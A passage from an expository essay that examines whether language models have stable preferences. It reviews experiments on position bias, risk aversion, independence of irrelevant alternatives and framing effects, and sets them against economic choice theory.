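| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

(The paper's discussion gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but its results list Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857.)

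Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, so when both letters named the same portfolio, they nearly always picked the same letter. The researchers therefore asked each question in both orders and averaged out the effect of position before scoring monotonicity, transitivity, continuity and IIA. The high scores on these tests apply to a quantity computed from two prompts, so a user who asks in only one order may get a different answer.

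How much position bias matters depends on the question. When one portfolio was better on both counts, the open-weight models chose it in both orders in all 1,260 comparisons, so monotonicity doesn't depend on the correction. When the models had to trade return against risk, they picked the same position in both orders in 14% of comparisons, so swapping the order changed which portfolio they chose. For portfolios that the fitted utility rated as equal, the figure was 42%. These figures, from Buchanan and Foster's appendix, contradict their main discussion, which says that position bias appears only when the portfolios are identical and so has no economic consequence. A wrong pick between two nearly equal portfolios makes little difference. The 14% matters more, because questions that trade return against risk are the ones that reveal an attitude to risk.

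### How cautious are the models?

To estimate that attitude, the researchers gave V a specific form:

V = μ − ρ(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and ρ (β in the paper) measures risk aversion. A chooser with ρ = 0 considers only the expected return, and a higher ρ means a larger penalty for risk. All twelve estimates of ρ were positive, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011.

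For example, one portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 15, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30. The second is better if ρ is below 4/755, or about 0.0053. By the fitted formula, Qwen 3 (8B) takes the riskier portfolio 63% of the time, and Ministral 3 takes the safer one 61% of the time. Someone who delegated this decision could get a different portfolio depending on which company's model she used.

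This is good evidence for the preference interpretation, at least in this domain. Mazeika and colleagues needed 1,000 adjustable numbers to describe 500 outcomes, whereas κ and ρ alone account for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' position-corrected logit gaps. Those figures come from 680 pairs of portfolios selected to make the estimates precise. With pairs drawn at random from the same range, the two numbers explained only 48% to 71% of the variation, but the estimates of ρ hardly changed. If the models' choices were merely a list of responses to prompts, there would be no reason to expect two numbers to describe them so well.

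Changing the wording of the question gave less consistent results. Buchanan and Foster also ran a terse version, which dropped most of the conversational phrasing and listed the figures, and another that replaced words such as "choose" with synonyms. Gemma 4's estimated risk aversion (ρ) stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three versions. The smaller Llama model's estimate was 0.0091 in the original wording, 0.0058 with the synonyms and 0.0002, close to no risk aversion, in the terse version. Ministral's estimate fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 in both rewordings. Under the fitted formula, both of these models would switch to the riskier portfolio in the example above when the question is terse.

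For some models, changing the wording affects the estimate as much as changing the model. On this test, the preference interpretation fits Gemma 4 well and the small Llama model badly, even though both use the same softmax rule. Researchers therefore have to compare prompts to learn most of what they would want to know about a model's preferences.

The small Llama model also did badly in a different setting. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 choices between hotel rooms and used a logit model to estimate what each would pay for a harbour view or access to the hotel club. This worked for GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. With Llama 3.1 (8B) and three other small models, they repeatedly found poor fits, models that always chose the first room, and estimates that implied a preference for higher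 prices, so they left these models out.

The models also made these hotel choices at a temperature of zero, so the random term in the fitted logit model mostly absorbs whatever the formula misses about particular rooms. This term differs from the Gumbel shock in the derivation, although both are called noise.

### What a useless option does to the odds

None of the twelve models fully satisfied independence of irrelevant alternatives either, even after the correction for position. The softmax formula implies this property if utilities are fixed, because the odds of A against B are then exp((z_A − z_B)/T), which does not depend on any other option. The psychologist Duncan Luce made the property an axiom of choice in 1959.

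People also violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), sometimes for good reason. Suppose a commuter takes her car half the time and a red bus half the time, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. If IIA holds, the odds between the car and the red bus stay even, and since the buses are identical, each of the three options gets a third of her trips. More plausibly, she still drives half the time and splits her other trips between the buses. A chooser who violates IIA may therefore still have preferences, with random shocks that are correlated across options, as they would be for two identical buses. According to the documentation of the statistics program Stata, only models with errors that are independent across options have the IIA property.

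This excuse is weaker for the portfolio test, because the third portfolio was worse than both of the others on both counts. A single comparison scores 0.5 if adding the third portfolio triples the odds between the other two or cuts them to a third, and 0.122 if it changes them by a factor of about 15. Gemma 4 averaged 0.122. The smaller Llama averaged 0.920, which corresponds to a change of about 17%.

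The IIA test measures shifts in logits, and Gemma 4's logits are much larger than the small Llama's, so its worse score doesn't show that it is less stable. Ignoring the risk term, an extra percentage point of return adds nearly 1.5 to a portfolio's logit in Gemma 4 and 0.04 in the small Llama. If we treat each average score as a single comparison and divide by κ, the third portfolio shifted Gemma 4's valuation by the equivalent of about 1.8 percentage points of return and the small Llama's by about 4.2. This rough calculation reverses the order of the two models. A decisive model can therefore get a very poor IIA score from a modest inconsistency.

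Buchanan and Foster suggest that position bias and IIA failures have a common cause, because the models with the worst position bias also had the largest IIA violations. That is true of Gemma 4 and the larger Qwen model, but Gemini had a reflexivity score of zero and did well on IIA, while Gemma 2 had the reverse pattern. Across all twelve models, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.24, so the evidence for a common cause is weak.

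Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran a larger test of IIA in a setting where the answers have nothing to do with preference. Their paper, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studies Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and made about 300,000 calls, mostly asking Jev to sort customers' questions by subject. For questions where the right label and its strongest rival were both plausible, adding any third label shifted the odds between the two by more than random variation could explain, typically by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.7.

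Even adding a news topic unrelated to banking shifted the odds between the other two labels, although the new label received at most 0.1% of the probability. Correlated shocks can't explain this, because in any mixture of fixed rankings, adding such a label could lower the probability of either of the others by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Rajput and colleagues ran the same test on two other systems. One scores each label separately before comparing them, and its odds barely moved. The other was a small language model with all the labels listed in its prompt, and its odds typically shifted by a factor of two to three. The contrast suggests that the failures arise because the language model computes each option's score from a prompt that contains all the options, so adding one can change the scores of the others.

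Scoring the options separately can remedy this, but it may also reduce accuracy. When the researchers asked Jev a yes/no question about each label, the ratios between its answers became almost perfectly stable, but it chose the right label 8.7 percentage points less often. Comparing the options may have helped Jev choose correctly, even though it made Jev's scores depend on the list.

In preference experiments, utilities estimated from two-option questions may therefore not predict choices from longer lists. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) tested this directly on two models that, like Jev, choose among labels. It combined the odds from pairs of labels to predict choices from a longer list, and the predicted probability of the correct label was off by 9 to 23 percentage points on average.

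### Training a model to have a given preference

Buchanan and Foster then changed the smaller Llama's attitude to risk. They fine-tuned it so that the gap between its logits for "A" and "B" matched the gap implied by a chosen value of ρ. The target was 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, for one version and 0.0045 for the other. On menus that had not appeared in training, the estimated values of ρ were 0.000087 and 0.004560.

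The researchers state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the estimates are about four and three and a half reported standard errors away from them. These differences are small in practical terms, and the experiment works as a check on the method because it shows that when a model has a known utility function over portfolios, the estimator recovers it closely.

The fine-tuned models also did well on most of the six tests, with reflexivity above 0.98 in both. This is less informative than it sounds, because the training directly penalised failures of those tests, such as unequal treatment of identical portfolios and changes in the odds when a useless option appeared.

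An earlier training run targeted the utility gaps without the full set of penalties. It also recovered both values of ρ almost exactly, and κ and ρ explained more than 99% of the variation in the logit gaps. But the IIA score fell from 0.920 before training to 0.587 for the more cautious version and 0.355 for the risk-neutral one. So a model can follow a utility function almost perfectly in two-option questions and still choose differently between the same two portfolios when a third is on the list. With the full set of penalties, the scores were 0.800 and 0.948, respectively.

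This somewhat supports the preference interpretation. Training can give a language model a ranking that is fairly stable across several kinds of prompt, so softmax and sampling don't rule one out. But researchers trained this model to pass the tests, so its results don't show that ordinary models, whose developers had other goals, also have a stable ranking.

### When the model reasons before it answers

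All of these results come from answers of a single token, and many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token of the reasoning still comes from softmax, so the equivalence holds at every step, but it now concerns words such as "the" and "however". What the experimenter wants to know is the probability of the final answer:

P(A | prompt) = Σ_r P(r | prompt) × P(A | prompt, r)

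The sum runs over every piece of reasoning r the model might write. For any one r, the final letter follows a logit. The probability of "A" is an average of these logits, and an average of logits generally isn't a logit with fixed utilities. Economists call such an average a mixed logit. As *Logic-Logit* (2026) explains, they use it for populations in which each person follows a logit, but tastes vary between people in a way the researcher can't see.

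A mixture can violate IIA even if every component obeys it. Suppose a model books a room for a traveller, and half the time it reasons about price and half the time about comfort. When it reasons about price, it favors a hostel over a hotel by 9 to 1, and when it reasons about comfort, it favors the hotel by 9 to 1. Overall, it picks each half the time. Now add a second hostel just like the first, which plays the same role as the blue bus in the commuter example. When the model reasons about price, the three options have weights of 9, 1 and 9, so the hotel gets 5% and each hostel 47%. When it reasons about comfort, the weights are 1, 9 and 1, so the hotel gets 82% and each hostel 9%. On average, the hotel gets 44% and each hostel 28%. The overall odds between the hotel and the first hostel have gone from even to about 3 to 2, although the odds within each line of reasoning are still 9 to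 1.

The example assumes that the second hostel doesn't change what the model reasons about. In practice it might, which would be another source of IIA failures.

Reusens and colleagues decided against a mixed logit for their hotel data because, they argued, one model with one prompt is a single chooser, not a population with different tastes. That seems right when the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, the different arguments it might write correspond to the members of a population, and its overall choice probabilities are a mixture over those arguments. Reading the logits at the end of one written argument measures only one component of that mixture.

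When Buchanan and Foster had four of the open-weight models explain themselves before choosing, position bias grew in all four and changed direction in one. For the smaller Llama, being listed first was worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and about 14 with it. Estimated risk aversion fell in two of the models and rose in the other two, so the attitude to risk in an immediate answer was a poor guide to the attitude after reasoning. These are small models, and stronger ones may behave differently.

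### What goes into a logit?

The equivalence takes the logits as given, so it doesn't show whether they reflect what a model values or what tends to come next in text. How the model was trained gives some evidence. After pre-training, a logit mostly reflects how likely a token is in text of that kind. When developers then train the model with rewards, they usually also penalise it for moving too far from the pre-trained model.

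Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analysed this procedure. If π₀ is the distribution over answers before reward training, π the distribution after it and r the reward for each answer, the training tries to maximise

average reward under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty (it has nothing to do with the guilt parameter β in the dictator game). Without a penalty, the best the model can do is put all its probability on the single answer with the highest reward. With the penalty, the best distribution is

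π*(answer) = π₀(answer) × exp(r(answer)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also gives, takes one step: the quantity to maximise equals β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first part doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest when π and π* are the same.

For example, before reward training a model gives "A" and "B" odds of 1 to 4, so it answers "A" 20% of the time. The reward for "A" is higher by 2, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds of "A" by e², or 7.39, which makes them 1.85 to 1. After training, the model answers "A" about 65% of the time.

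At a temperature of 1, the logit for "A" is 0.61 higher than the logit for "B". The pre-trained model contributes −1.39 to that gap, and the reward contributes +2. A model whose reward did not distinguish between "A" and "B" would have the same gap if its pre-trained odds were 1.85 to 1 in favor of "A". An experimenter who treats this gap as a difference in utility can't tell the two models apart, though only one of them learned from rewards to favor "A".

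Someone who thinks models have preferences could reply that the preference is in the reward term, and the pre-trained odds are more like a habit. Economists have models of people with this structure. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) describes work in which a decision-maker maximises utility minus a penalty for departing from their prior beliefs, and one version measures that penalty with the same KL divergence. We would still say that such a person has preferences, even though their choices also depend on their prior beliefs. The fact that developers chose the rewards is no objection either, since people get many of their tastes from their upbringing.

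This version of the preference interpretation makes the measurement harder, but it is still possible if the developer has published the model from before reward training. An experimenter can give both models the same prompt. The change in the log-odds, multiplied by β, should equal the difference in reward. In the example, the change in the log-odds is 0.61 − (−1.39) = 2.

However, the formula describes an ideal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that reward training approaches this distribution only as it converges, and that in practice explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early. The rewards usually come from a second model trained to imitate human judgements, and the judges often disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which pairs of judges agreed 68% and 72% of the time. A reward difference that an experimenter recovers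 from the logits is therefore an estimate of what the training encouraged, which the model may have learned imperfectly.

The formula also shows how a model could reverse its choice when the wording changes, even if the difference in reward between the two outcomes stays fixed. Suppose a new wording lowers the pre-trained odds of "A" from 1:4 to 1:8 and leaves the reward gap at 2. The model's probability of answering "A" falls from 65% to 48%. The majority answer changes without any change in preference, if the preference is the reward gap.

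## How can the prompt be made part of the model of choice?

A change of wording can reverse a language model's answer whether or not the model has a preference, so any theory of its choices has to include the wording. Economists faced the same problem with people, because shoppers respond to the order of a list or to a box the seller has already ticked. Bernheim and Rangel point out in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2007) that standard economics assumes such conditions make no difference. They and another pair of economists proposed recording the conditions of each choice along with the options.

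### Menus and frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, write a choice problem as a pair (A, f), where A is the menu of options and f is the frame, observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. An extended choice function, c(A, f), gives the option chosen from each menu in each frame. In a forced choice between a sure 50 dollars and a gamble, those two options are the menu, and the frame includes their order, their labels and the phrasing of the question.

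Some changes alter the options themselves, as with the dinner guest's fruit. Salant and Rubinstein set such cases aside, but some experiments on prompt sensitivity include them, for example by changing the age of the person the model is choosing for.

The framework is useful only if someone records the frames. An observer who sees the choices but not the frames learns only which options the chooser takes from a menu at least some of the time. Salant and Rubinstein prove that for any such pattern, some frame-dependent chooser could produce it, so the pattern alone rules nothing out. Readers have much the same problem when a study shuffles the order of the options and publishes only pooled percentages.

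When the frame of each choice is recorded, different theories of how frames affect choice make different predictions. Salant and Rubinstein give an example from Herbert Simon in which a chooser goes down a list and takes the first option that is good enough, or the last one if none is. In another of their examples, the default option gets a bonus β added to its utility, and the chooser keeps it unless some other option is better by more than β. If we treat the first option as the default, either rule could make a language model answer "A" in both orders.

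Mazeika and colleagues reported GPT-4o's choices between a car and various sums of money, and only the bonus fits them. The car beat $1,000 in both orders, so if the chooser has a fixed standard of "good enough", the car meets it and $1,000 doesn't. But $10,000 beat the car in both orders, which would mean that the car doesn't meet it. The bonus explains all three results if the car and $3,000 are within β of each other, so that the order decides between them, and the other two sums are more than β from the car.

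The bonus also creates a problem for the view that "always A" means indifference. Salant and Rubinstein consider three options with utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and a bonus of 1.5 for whichever option comes first. A model that followed this rule would take the first option when choosing between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 3, but it would take 3 over 1 in either order. If the model were indifferent in the first two cases, it would also have to be indifferent between 1 and 3.

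A frame can also replace the chooser's whole ranking, which is more drastic than adding a bonus. Salant and Rubinstein describe a chooser with a separate complete ranking for each frame, as if each frame brought a different consideration to mind. Within any one frame, this chooser is consistent and would pass GARP, so an experimenter would have to compare frames to find out that there was more than one ranking.

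### Rankings that no frame reverses

One response is to keep only the rankings that hold in every frame. In *Beyond revealed preference* (2009), Bernheim and Rangel rank x strictly above y, written x P* y, if the chooser never picks y when x is available, whatever the frame.

P* can't contain a loop. Suppose that x P* y, y P* z and z P* x, and that the chooser is offered all three. She can't take y because x is available, z because y is, or x because z is. But she has to take one of them, so the loop is impossible. The drawback is that P* leaves many pairs unranked, including every pair where the choice reverses from one frame to another.

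Salant and Rubinstein use a similar relation based only on menus of two. It ranks at least as many pairs, since it requires less, but the argument above relied on a menu of three and no longer works. They need an extra assumption about larger menus to rule out loops. Most experiments on language models offer two options at a time, so loops are possible there too.

Neither relation suits a chooser that answers at random. At a temperature of 1 a model will occasionally take almost any option, and a single stray "B" in a thousand samples would remove the pair from P*. The following extension to probabilities comes from neither paper. Replace c(A, f) with the response distribution P(x | A, f), choose a threshold of 10%, and rank x above y if

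P(y | A, f) ≤ 0.1 for every frame f in F and every menu A that contains both x and y

where F is a stated list of frames. In a two-option question, x has to win at least 90% of the time in every frame on the list.

The argument about loops carries over in a weaker form. In a loop of n options, each has at most a 10% chance of being chosen when all n are on the menu. If the model always picks something from the menu, the chances add up to 100%, so n must be at least ten. A threshold of 5% would rule out loops of fewer than 20 options. An experiment that uses only two-option questions has no such guarantee, because each comparison is a separate prompt, and a model could firmly choose x over y, y over z and z over x.

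Changing the temperature can change whether a pair passes, but not whether the majority reverses, at least for one-token answers. In the invented experiment, the 80% and 45% probabilities of choosing the sure 50 dollars become 94% and 40% at a temperature of 0.5, and the pair stays unranked at any temperature.

This is a strict standard, and arguably too strict. One odd prompt is enough to remove a pair, and an instruction to answer "B" whatever the question would remove all of them. The length of the list also matters, because adding frames can only shorten the ranking. Two researchers with different lists could therefore disagree about whether a model prefers x to y without disagreeing about any of its answers. (Bernheim and Rangel designed P* to judge what makes people better off, which is a further step. Salant and Rubinstein doubt that choices identify well-being, and *Decisions with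 Endogenous Frames* argues that frames themselves matter for welfare.)

### Averaging over question forms

The alternative is to average over frames instead of requiring them to agree. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave an early statement of this approach for language models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They asked a model about each moral dilemma in several question forms and defined four quantities.

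The first is the action likelihood, the probability that the model's answer expresses a given action under one question form. It adds together all the answers that mean the same thing, so "A" and a full sentence repeating the action both count. Averaging it over K question forms gives

p̄(action) = (1/K) Σ_k P(action | form k)

The third quantity, entropy, measures how uncertain a response distribution is:

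H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy is 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two. The fourth is the consistency of the answers across question forms, calculated as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is the entropy of the average of the answer distributions minus the average of their entropies. With two question forms, it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.

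In the invented experiment, the model takes the sure sum 62.5% of the time on average, which gives an entropy of 0.954 bits. The entropies for the two prompts are 0.722 and 0.993 bits, or 0.857 on average. The divergence is the difference, 0.097 bits, and it measures how much of the uncertainty comes from the order of the options. A model that took the sure sum 62.5% of the time in both orders would look the same in the pooled data but have a divergence of 0.

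A high score can still be misleading. The model in the invented experiment scores 0.90, although its majority answer reverses when the options swap places. The score measures how different the two distributions are, and 80% and 45% aren't very different by this measure. Researchers who want to know about reversals have to count them separately.

### Separating content from position

Averaging percentages can also hide a real preference when position bias is strong, as it did in the invented choice between a car and cash. Log-odds are a better measure. Here they are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of taking the sure sum to the chance of taking the gamble. In the invented experiment, the log-odds are the logit gaps found earlier, 1.386 when the sure sum comes first and −0.201 when it comes second.

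Suppose that the options themselves contribute an amount c to the log-odds, and that first place adds b to whichever option occupies it. Then

c + b = 1.386

c − b = −0.201

Half the sum of the equations gives c = 0.593, and half their difference gives b = 0.793. Position therefore matters more than content, which is why the majority reverses. Without the position effect, the model would take the sure sum 64% of the time, close to the pooled 62.5%. The gap is much larger for the heavily biased model with the car and the cash, where this method gives the underlying 73% and pooling gave 52%.

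Working with log-odds also removes the effect of temperature on the comparison. Halving the temperature doubles both c and b and leaves the ratio between them at 0.75. At a temperature of zero, though, the model answers "A" every time in both orders, so the pooled rate is 50% and the model looks indifferent. An experimenter who can't see the logits should therefore sample at a temperature above zero.

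Two equations with two unknowns always have a solution, so the calculation doesn't test whether content and position add up in this way. Further questions could test this. If both letters stood for the same 50 dollars, c would be zero and the model should answer "A" 69% of the time. If the experimenter raised the sure sum to 55 dollars, c should rise and b should stay the same.

The portfolio experiment by Buchanan and Foster provides a rough check on whether position has a constant effect. If two options are exactly tied and first place always adds the same positive amount, a model should favor the same position in both orders every time. For portfolios that the fitted utility rated as equal, this happened in only 42% of comparisons. Either the fitted utility misses something about the portfolios, or the effect of position varies from question to question. If the effect varies, correcting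 for order would still remove the average bias, but c and a single b would not be enough to predict a model's answer in one particular order.

Even if the sum is right, it is unclear what c is. On the preference interpretation, c is the model's mild preference for the sure sum of money, and b is a systematic error in measuring it. On the response-distribution interpretation, c is an average over two prompts and does not correspond to any single prompt a user could send. The invented model has a c above zero but no ranking under the 10% rule. The case for treating b as an error is good when the frame is the order of two sums of money, but weaker when the experimenter has changed the wording, and it has to be made separately for each kind of frame.

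### Layouts, scales and the chance to abstain

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, measured how much framing changes the answers of five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with a four-point scale. In some prompts they reversed the direction of the scale, and in others they asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. Neither change affects what any answer means, but all five models gave significantly different answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries in the human survey, which was 0.114. A researcher who used only one prompt layout could therefore easily match a model with the wrong country.

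They also tested a less direct measure. GPT-4o rewrote 600 cover letters in pairs so that, for example, one version sounded individualist and the other collectivist. The models then rated their preference between the two versions. Changing the number of points on the answer scale significantly affected five of the six cultural dimensions. Three dimensions shifted when the models rated each letter separately, three when they had to give reasons first, and three when the prompt cast them as a job applicant or career coach instead of a hiring manager.

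Some of these changes are more than frames. Khan and colleagues chose the three roles because they should not lead to different views of a letter, but a career coach might reasonably value ambition more than a hiring manager does. Asking for reasons changes how the model arrives at its answer. The number of points on the scale and the direction of the survey answers are clearer examples of frames.

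Khan and colleagues then tested the claim that GPT-4o values lives differently from country to country. They asked it about every pair of the eleven countries in the original exchange-rate analysis, in both orders and at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o favored some countries over others when the answer scale had four points and no middle, but on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option in every comparison.

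Khan and colleagues conclude that the answers are largely constructed in response to the question's format. But in Salant and Rubinstein's notation, "No preference" is a new option on the menu, not a new frame, so the two results don't contradict each other. A person might choose "No preference" between nationalities when it is offered and still rank them in a regular way when it isn't. If GPT-4o were simply indifferent, its forced answers should show no pattern once both orders are averaged, but they did.

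The result still counts against an exchange rate of ten to one, since GPT-4o should express a preference that strong at least occasionally, even when it can abstain. The test could also offer GPT-4o a choice between saving ten lives in one country and eleven in another, with "No preference" still available. If it values all lives equally, it should save the eleven, so another "No preference" would be a refusal to compare rather than evidence of equal valuation.

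### Consistent in every format

The larger models look better on the shopping test. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the version that Chen and colleagues had given to GPT-3.5-Turbo. In their baseline, the model made 25 decisions one at a time, with the earlier ones still in the conversation, and named its own amounts. One variation put all 25 decisions in a single prompt, and another had the model pick from 21 listed allocations. They ran each version 100 times. The table gives average scores on Afriat's index.

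| Model and goods | Baseline | Single prompt | Listed allocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risky assets | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, self or stranger | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, risky assets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, self or stranger | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), risky assets | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), self or stranger | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
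| Qwen 2.5 (7B), risky assets | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), self or stranger | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

Listing the options had made GPT-3.5-Turbo much less consistent. It made almost no difference to GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, but it still made the two small models less consistent. This supports the preference interpretation, which predicts that better models depend less on the format.

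However, Afriat's index measures consistency within one format, so a chooser with a separate ranking for each format would score 1 in all of them. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues looked at the choices themselves, using the dictator game and other games about sharing and risk. Switching from a free answer to 21 listed amounts significantly changed the average decision in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task.

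That count overstates the problem somewhat. GPT-4o gave away exactly $50 in all 100 runs of the dictator game, and when a model varies so little, even a tiny shift is statistically significant. In the shopping test, two of the six significant effects of the single prompt were improvements of 0.006 and 0.001. At least one change in the games also had nothing to do with framing. In the ultimatum game, GPT-4o always said it would accept as little as $1, but the listed amounts went up in steps of $5, so its usual answer was no longer an option.

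Wang and colleagues also found that assigning the model a persona did not significantly change its consistency in the shopping test but did change about 36% of the average decisions in the games. We would expect this if each persona had its own consistent ranking, although the two results come from different tasks.

The length of the answer also matters. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave small models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. They inferred how much weight a model gives to values such as honesty and privacy, once from its short answers about what to do and once from longer answers in which it had to set out 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of preference. The two sets of weights correlated only weakly, and post-training improved the match modestly.

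The comparison is a strict test of the models' consistency, because the order of arguments in an essay only indirectly measures what would decide a choice. The longer answers also disagreed with one another when the number of arguments changed, so some of their mismatch with the short answers is probably measurement noise. But an experimenter still can't assume that the weights behind a model's "A" and "B" answers also apply to the advice it writes.

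### A stable centre

So far the frame has been something to average out or guard against. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, make it one of three factors in the values that a model expresses:

v = C(P, E)

P is the prior, meaning the dispositions that training has left in the model. E is the environment, mainly the prompt, and C is the reasoning that turns the two into an answer. As it stands, the equation is true of almost any program. It gains content when Zhang and colleagues approximate it as a sum:

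v = v_P + Δv_E + Δv_C + ε

Here v_P is the model's answer to a neutral prompt without reasoning, the next two terms are the shifts due to the prompt and to reasoning, and ε is the remainder. This has the same structure as the calculation with content and position, but with many more frames.

Zhang and colleagues asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each question against 625 backgrounds, which varied economic conditions, social norms, social hierarchy and risks to the community over five levels each. They then converted the answers into scores for ten values, such as power, tradition and benevolence. They describe two tendencies that seem to conflict. Models "swing", giving different answers when the context changes or even when the same question is repeated, but they also show "rigidity", with answers that stay around a centre and resist correction.

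The swings follow some patterns. Prompts about social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and prompts about hierarchy affected six. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism moved most easily, while those for universalism and benevolence hardly moved. When the models reasoned before answering, their overall sensitivity to context fell from 1.58 to 1.39, or about 12% (8% according to the paper), but their sensitivity to prompts about risk rose by 13%. The fitted equations for context predict how far the answers move, but not in which direction.

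Zhang and colleagues report, as evidence of a centre, that 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the population of any country in the survey. But this compares each model's variation across contexts with the variation among different people. A single person who answered the same questions against 625 backgrounds would presumably also vary less than a nation. The finding fits the idea that each model behaves like one respondent with a settled outlook, but it doesn't show that the outlook is unusually rigid.

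The researchers' own validation test suggests that a prompt is often enough to shift a model's score on a value by about as much as countries typically differ. For two small models and ten values each, they predicted the least demanding intervention that would produce this shift: a prompt, reasoning, further training, or a new round of pre-training. On new data, 14 of the 20 predictions were right. But a prompt alone was enough in 17 cases, so predicting a prompt every time would have been more accurate. Four of the five values predicted to need further training shifted with a prompt.

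In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) compare the effect of changing the prompt with that of changing the model. In their main experiment, they described a traveller and a departure airport to a model and asked it for the probability of each of 300 destinations. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure the difference between two sets of probabilities.

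| What changed | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Model: Llama 8B or 405B | 0.50 |
| Model: Llama 8B or 70B | 0.47 |
| Model: Llama 70B or 405B | 0.36 |
| Prompt: traveller's age | 0.33 |
| Prompt: regional airport or hub | 0.31 |
| Prompt: traveller's education | 0.26 |
| Prompt: with or without a described traveller | 0.13 |
| Prompt: summer or winter | 0.10 |

Replacing the smallest Llama model changed the probabilities more than any change to the prompt did. The difference between the two larger Llama models is too close to the effects of age and airport to tell which is larger. The Qwen and Mistral models differed less between sizes, by 0.14 to 0.28, but Huang and colleagues measured these differences in a single setting. Measured the same way, the Llama differences fall to between 0.17 and 0.33, and changing the model no longer clearly has a larger effect than changing the prompt.

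Most of these prompt changes aren't frames in Salant and Rubinstein's sense. A student and a pensioner may well want to fly to different places, so a model should change its answer when the traveller's age changes. Rephrasing the question and shuffling the list of airports are better tests of invariance. They changed the researchers' summary measures by only about 10% on average, and Chicago O'Hare stayed in the top five in every ordering. This is decent evidence of invariance, but the model was stating probabilities for somebody else's trip, and it might not choose at those rates if it had to pick a destination.

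Both studies support the preference interpretation in one important respect: different models respond differently to the same prompt. Each model contributes something to its answers that persists when the prompt changes, which Zhang and colleagues' equation represents with a separate term, v_P. A researcher can predict an answer better by knowing both the model and the question than by knowing the question alone.

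A model's persistent tendencies need not reflect a ranking of outcomes, though. In close cases, GPT-4o tends to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". This difference would show up as a model effect in any study that compared them, but it isn't a preference for any of the options offered.

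## Do the answers come from several rankings instead of one?

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because it draws each answer at random. Researchers who fit utilities to these answers usually treat the randomness as error around one fixed ranking. The model might instead have several rankings, with each answer following one of them.

### A distribution over rankings

Economists have a general model of this kind. It gives a probability to every possible ranking of the options. To make a choice, the chooser draws a ranking and takes whichever available option is highest in it. The probability of choosing x from a menu D is then

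P(x | D) = Σ ν(r), summed over every ranking r that puts x above everything else in D

where ν(r) is the probability of drawing ranking r. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) defines a random utility model in this way. The idea goes back to work by Block and Marschak in 1960, according to *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022). For choices between two options, *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) adds, comparing random utilities and drawing a random ranking come to the same thing.

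An independent-noise model is a special case, because adding a random error to each option's score produces a ranking each time. The general model also allows the errors to be related, so a chooser who likes one chocolate bar more than usual today may like all other chocolate more too.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) explain in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that this kind of randomness can arise because the answers come from people with different tastes or because one person's preferences vary. Psychologists have applied the general model to individuals. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, participants chose 15 times between each pair of five items, and the model assumed that a person's ranking is always transitive but can change from one choice to the next. Someone who fits this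 description has preferences in the economist's sense at every moment, but no lasting ranking. A language model that drew from several rankings could be described in the same way.

### The voting cycle

Suppose that a model draws one of these rankings for each answer, each with a probability of one third:

- A above B above C
- B above C above A
- C above A above B

Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Over many answers, the model therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The majority choices form a cycle even though every ranking is transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785 for voters in an election.

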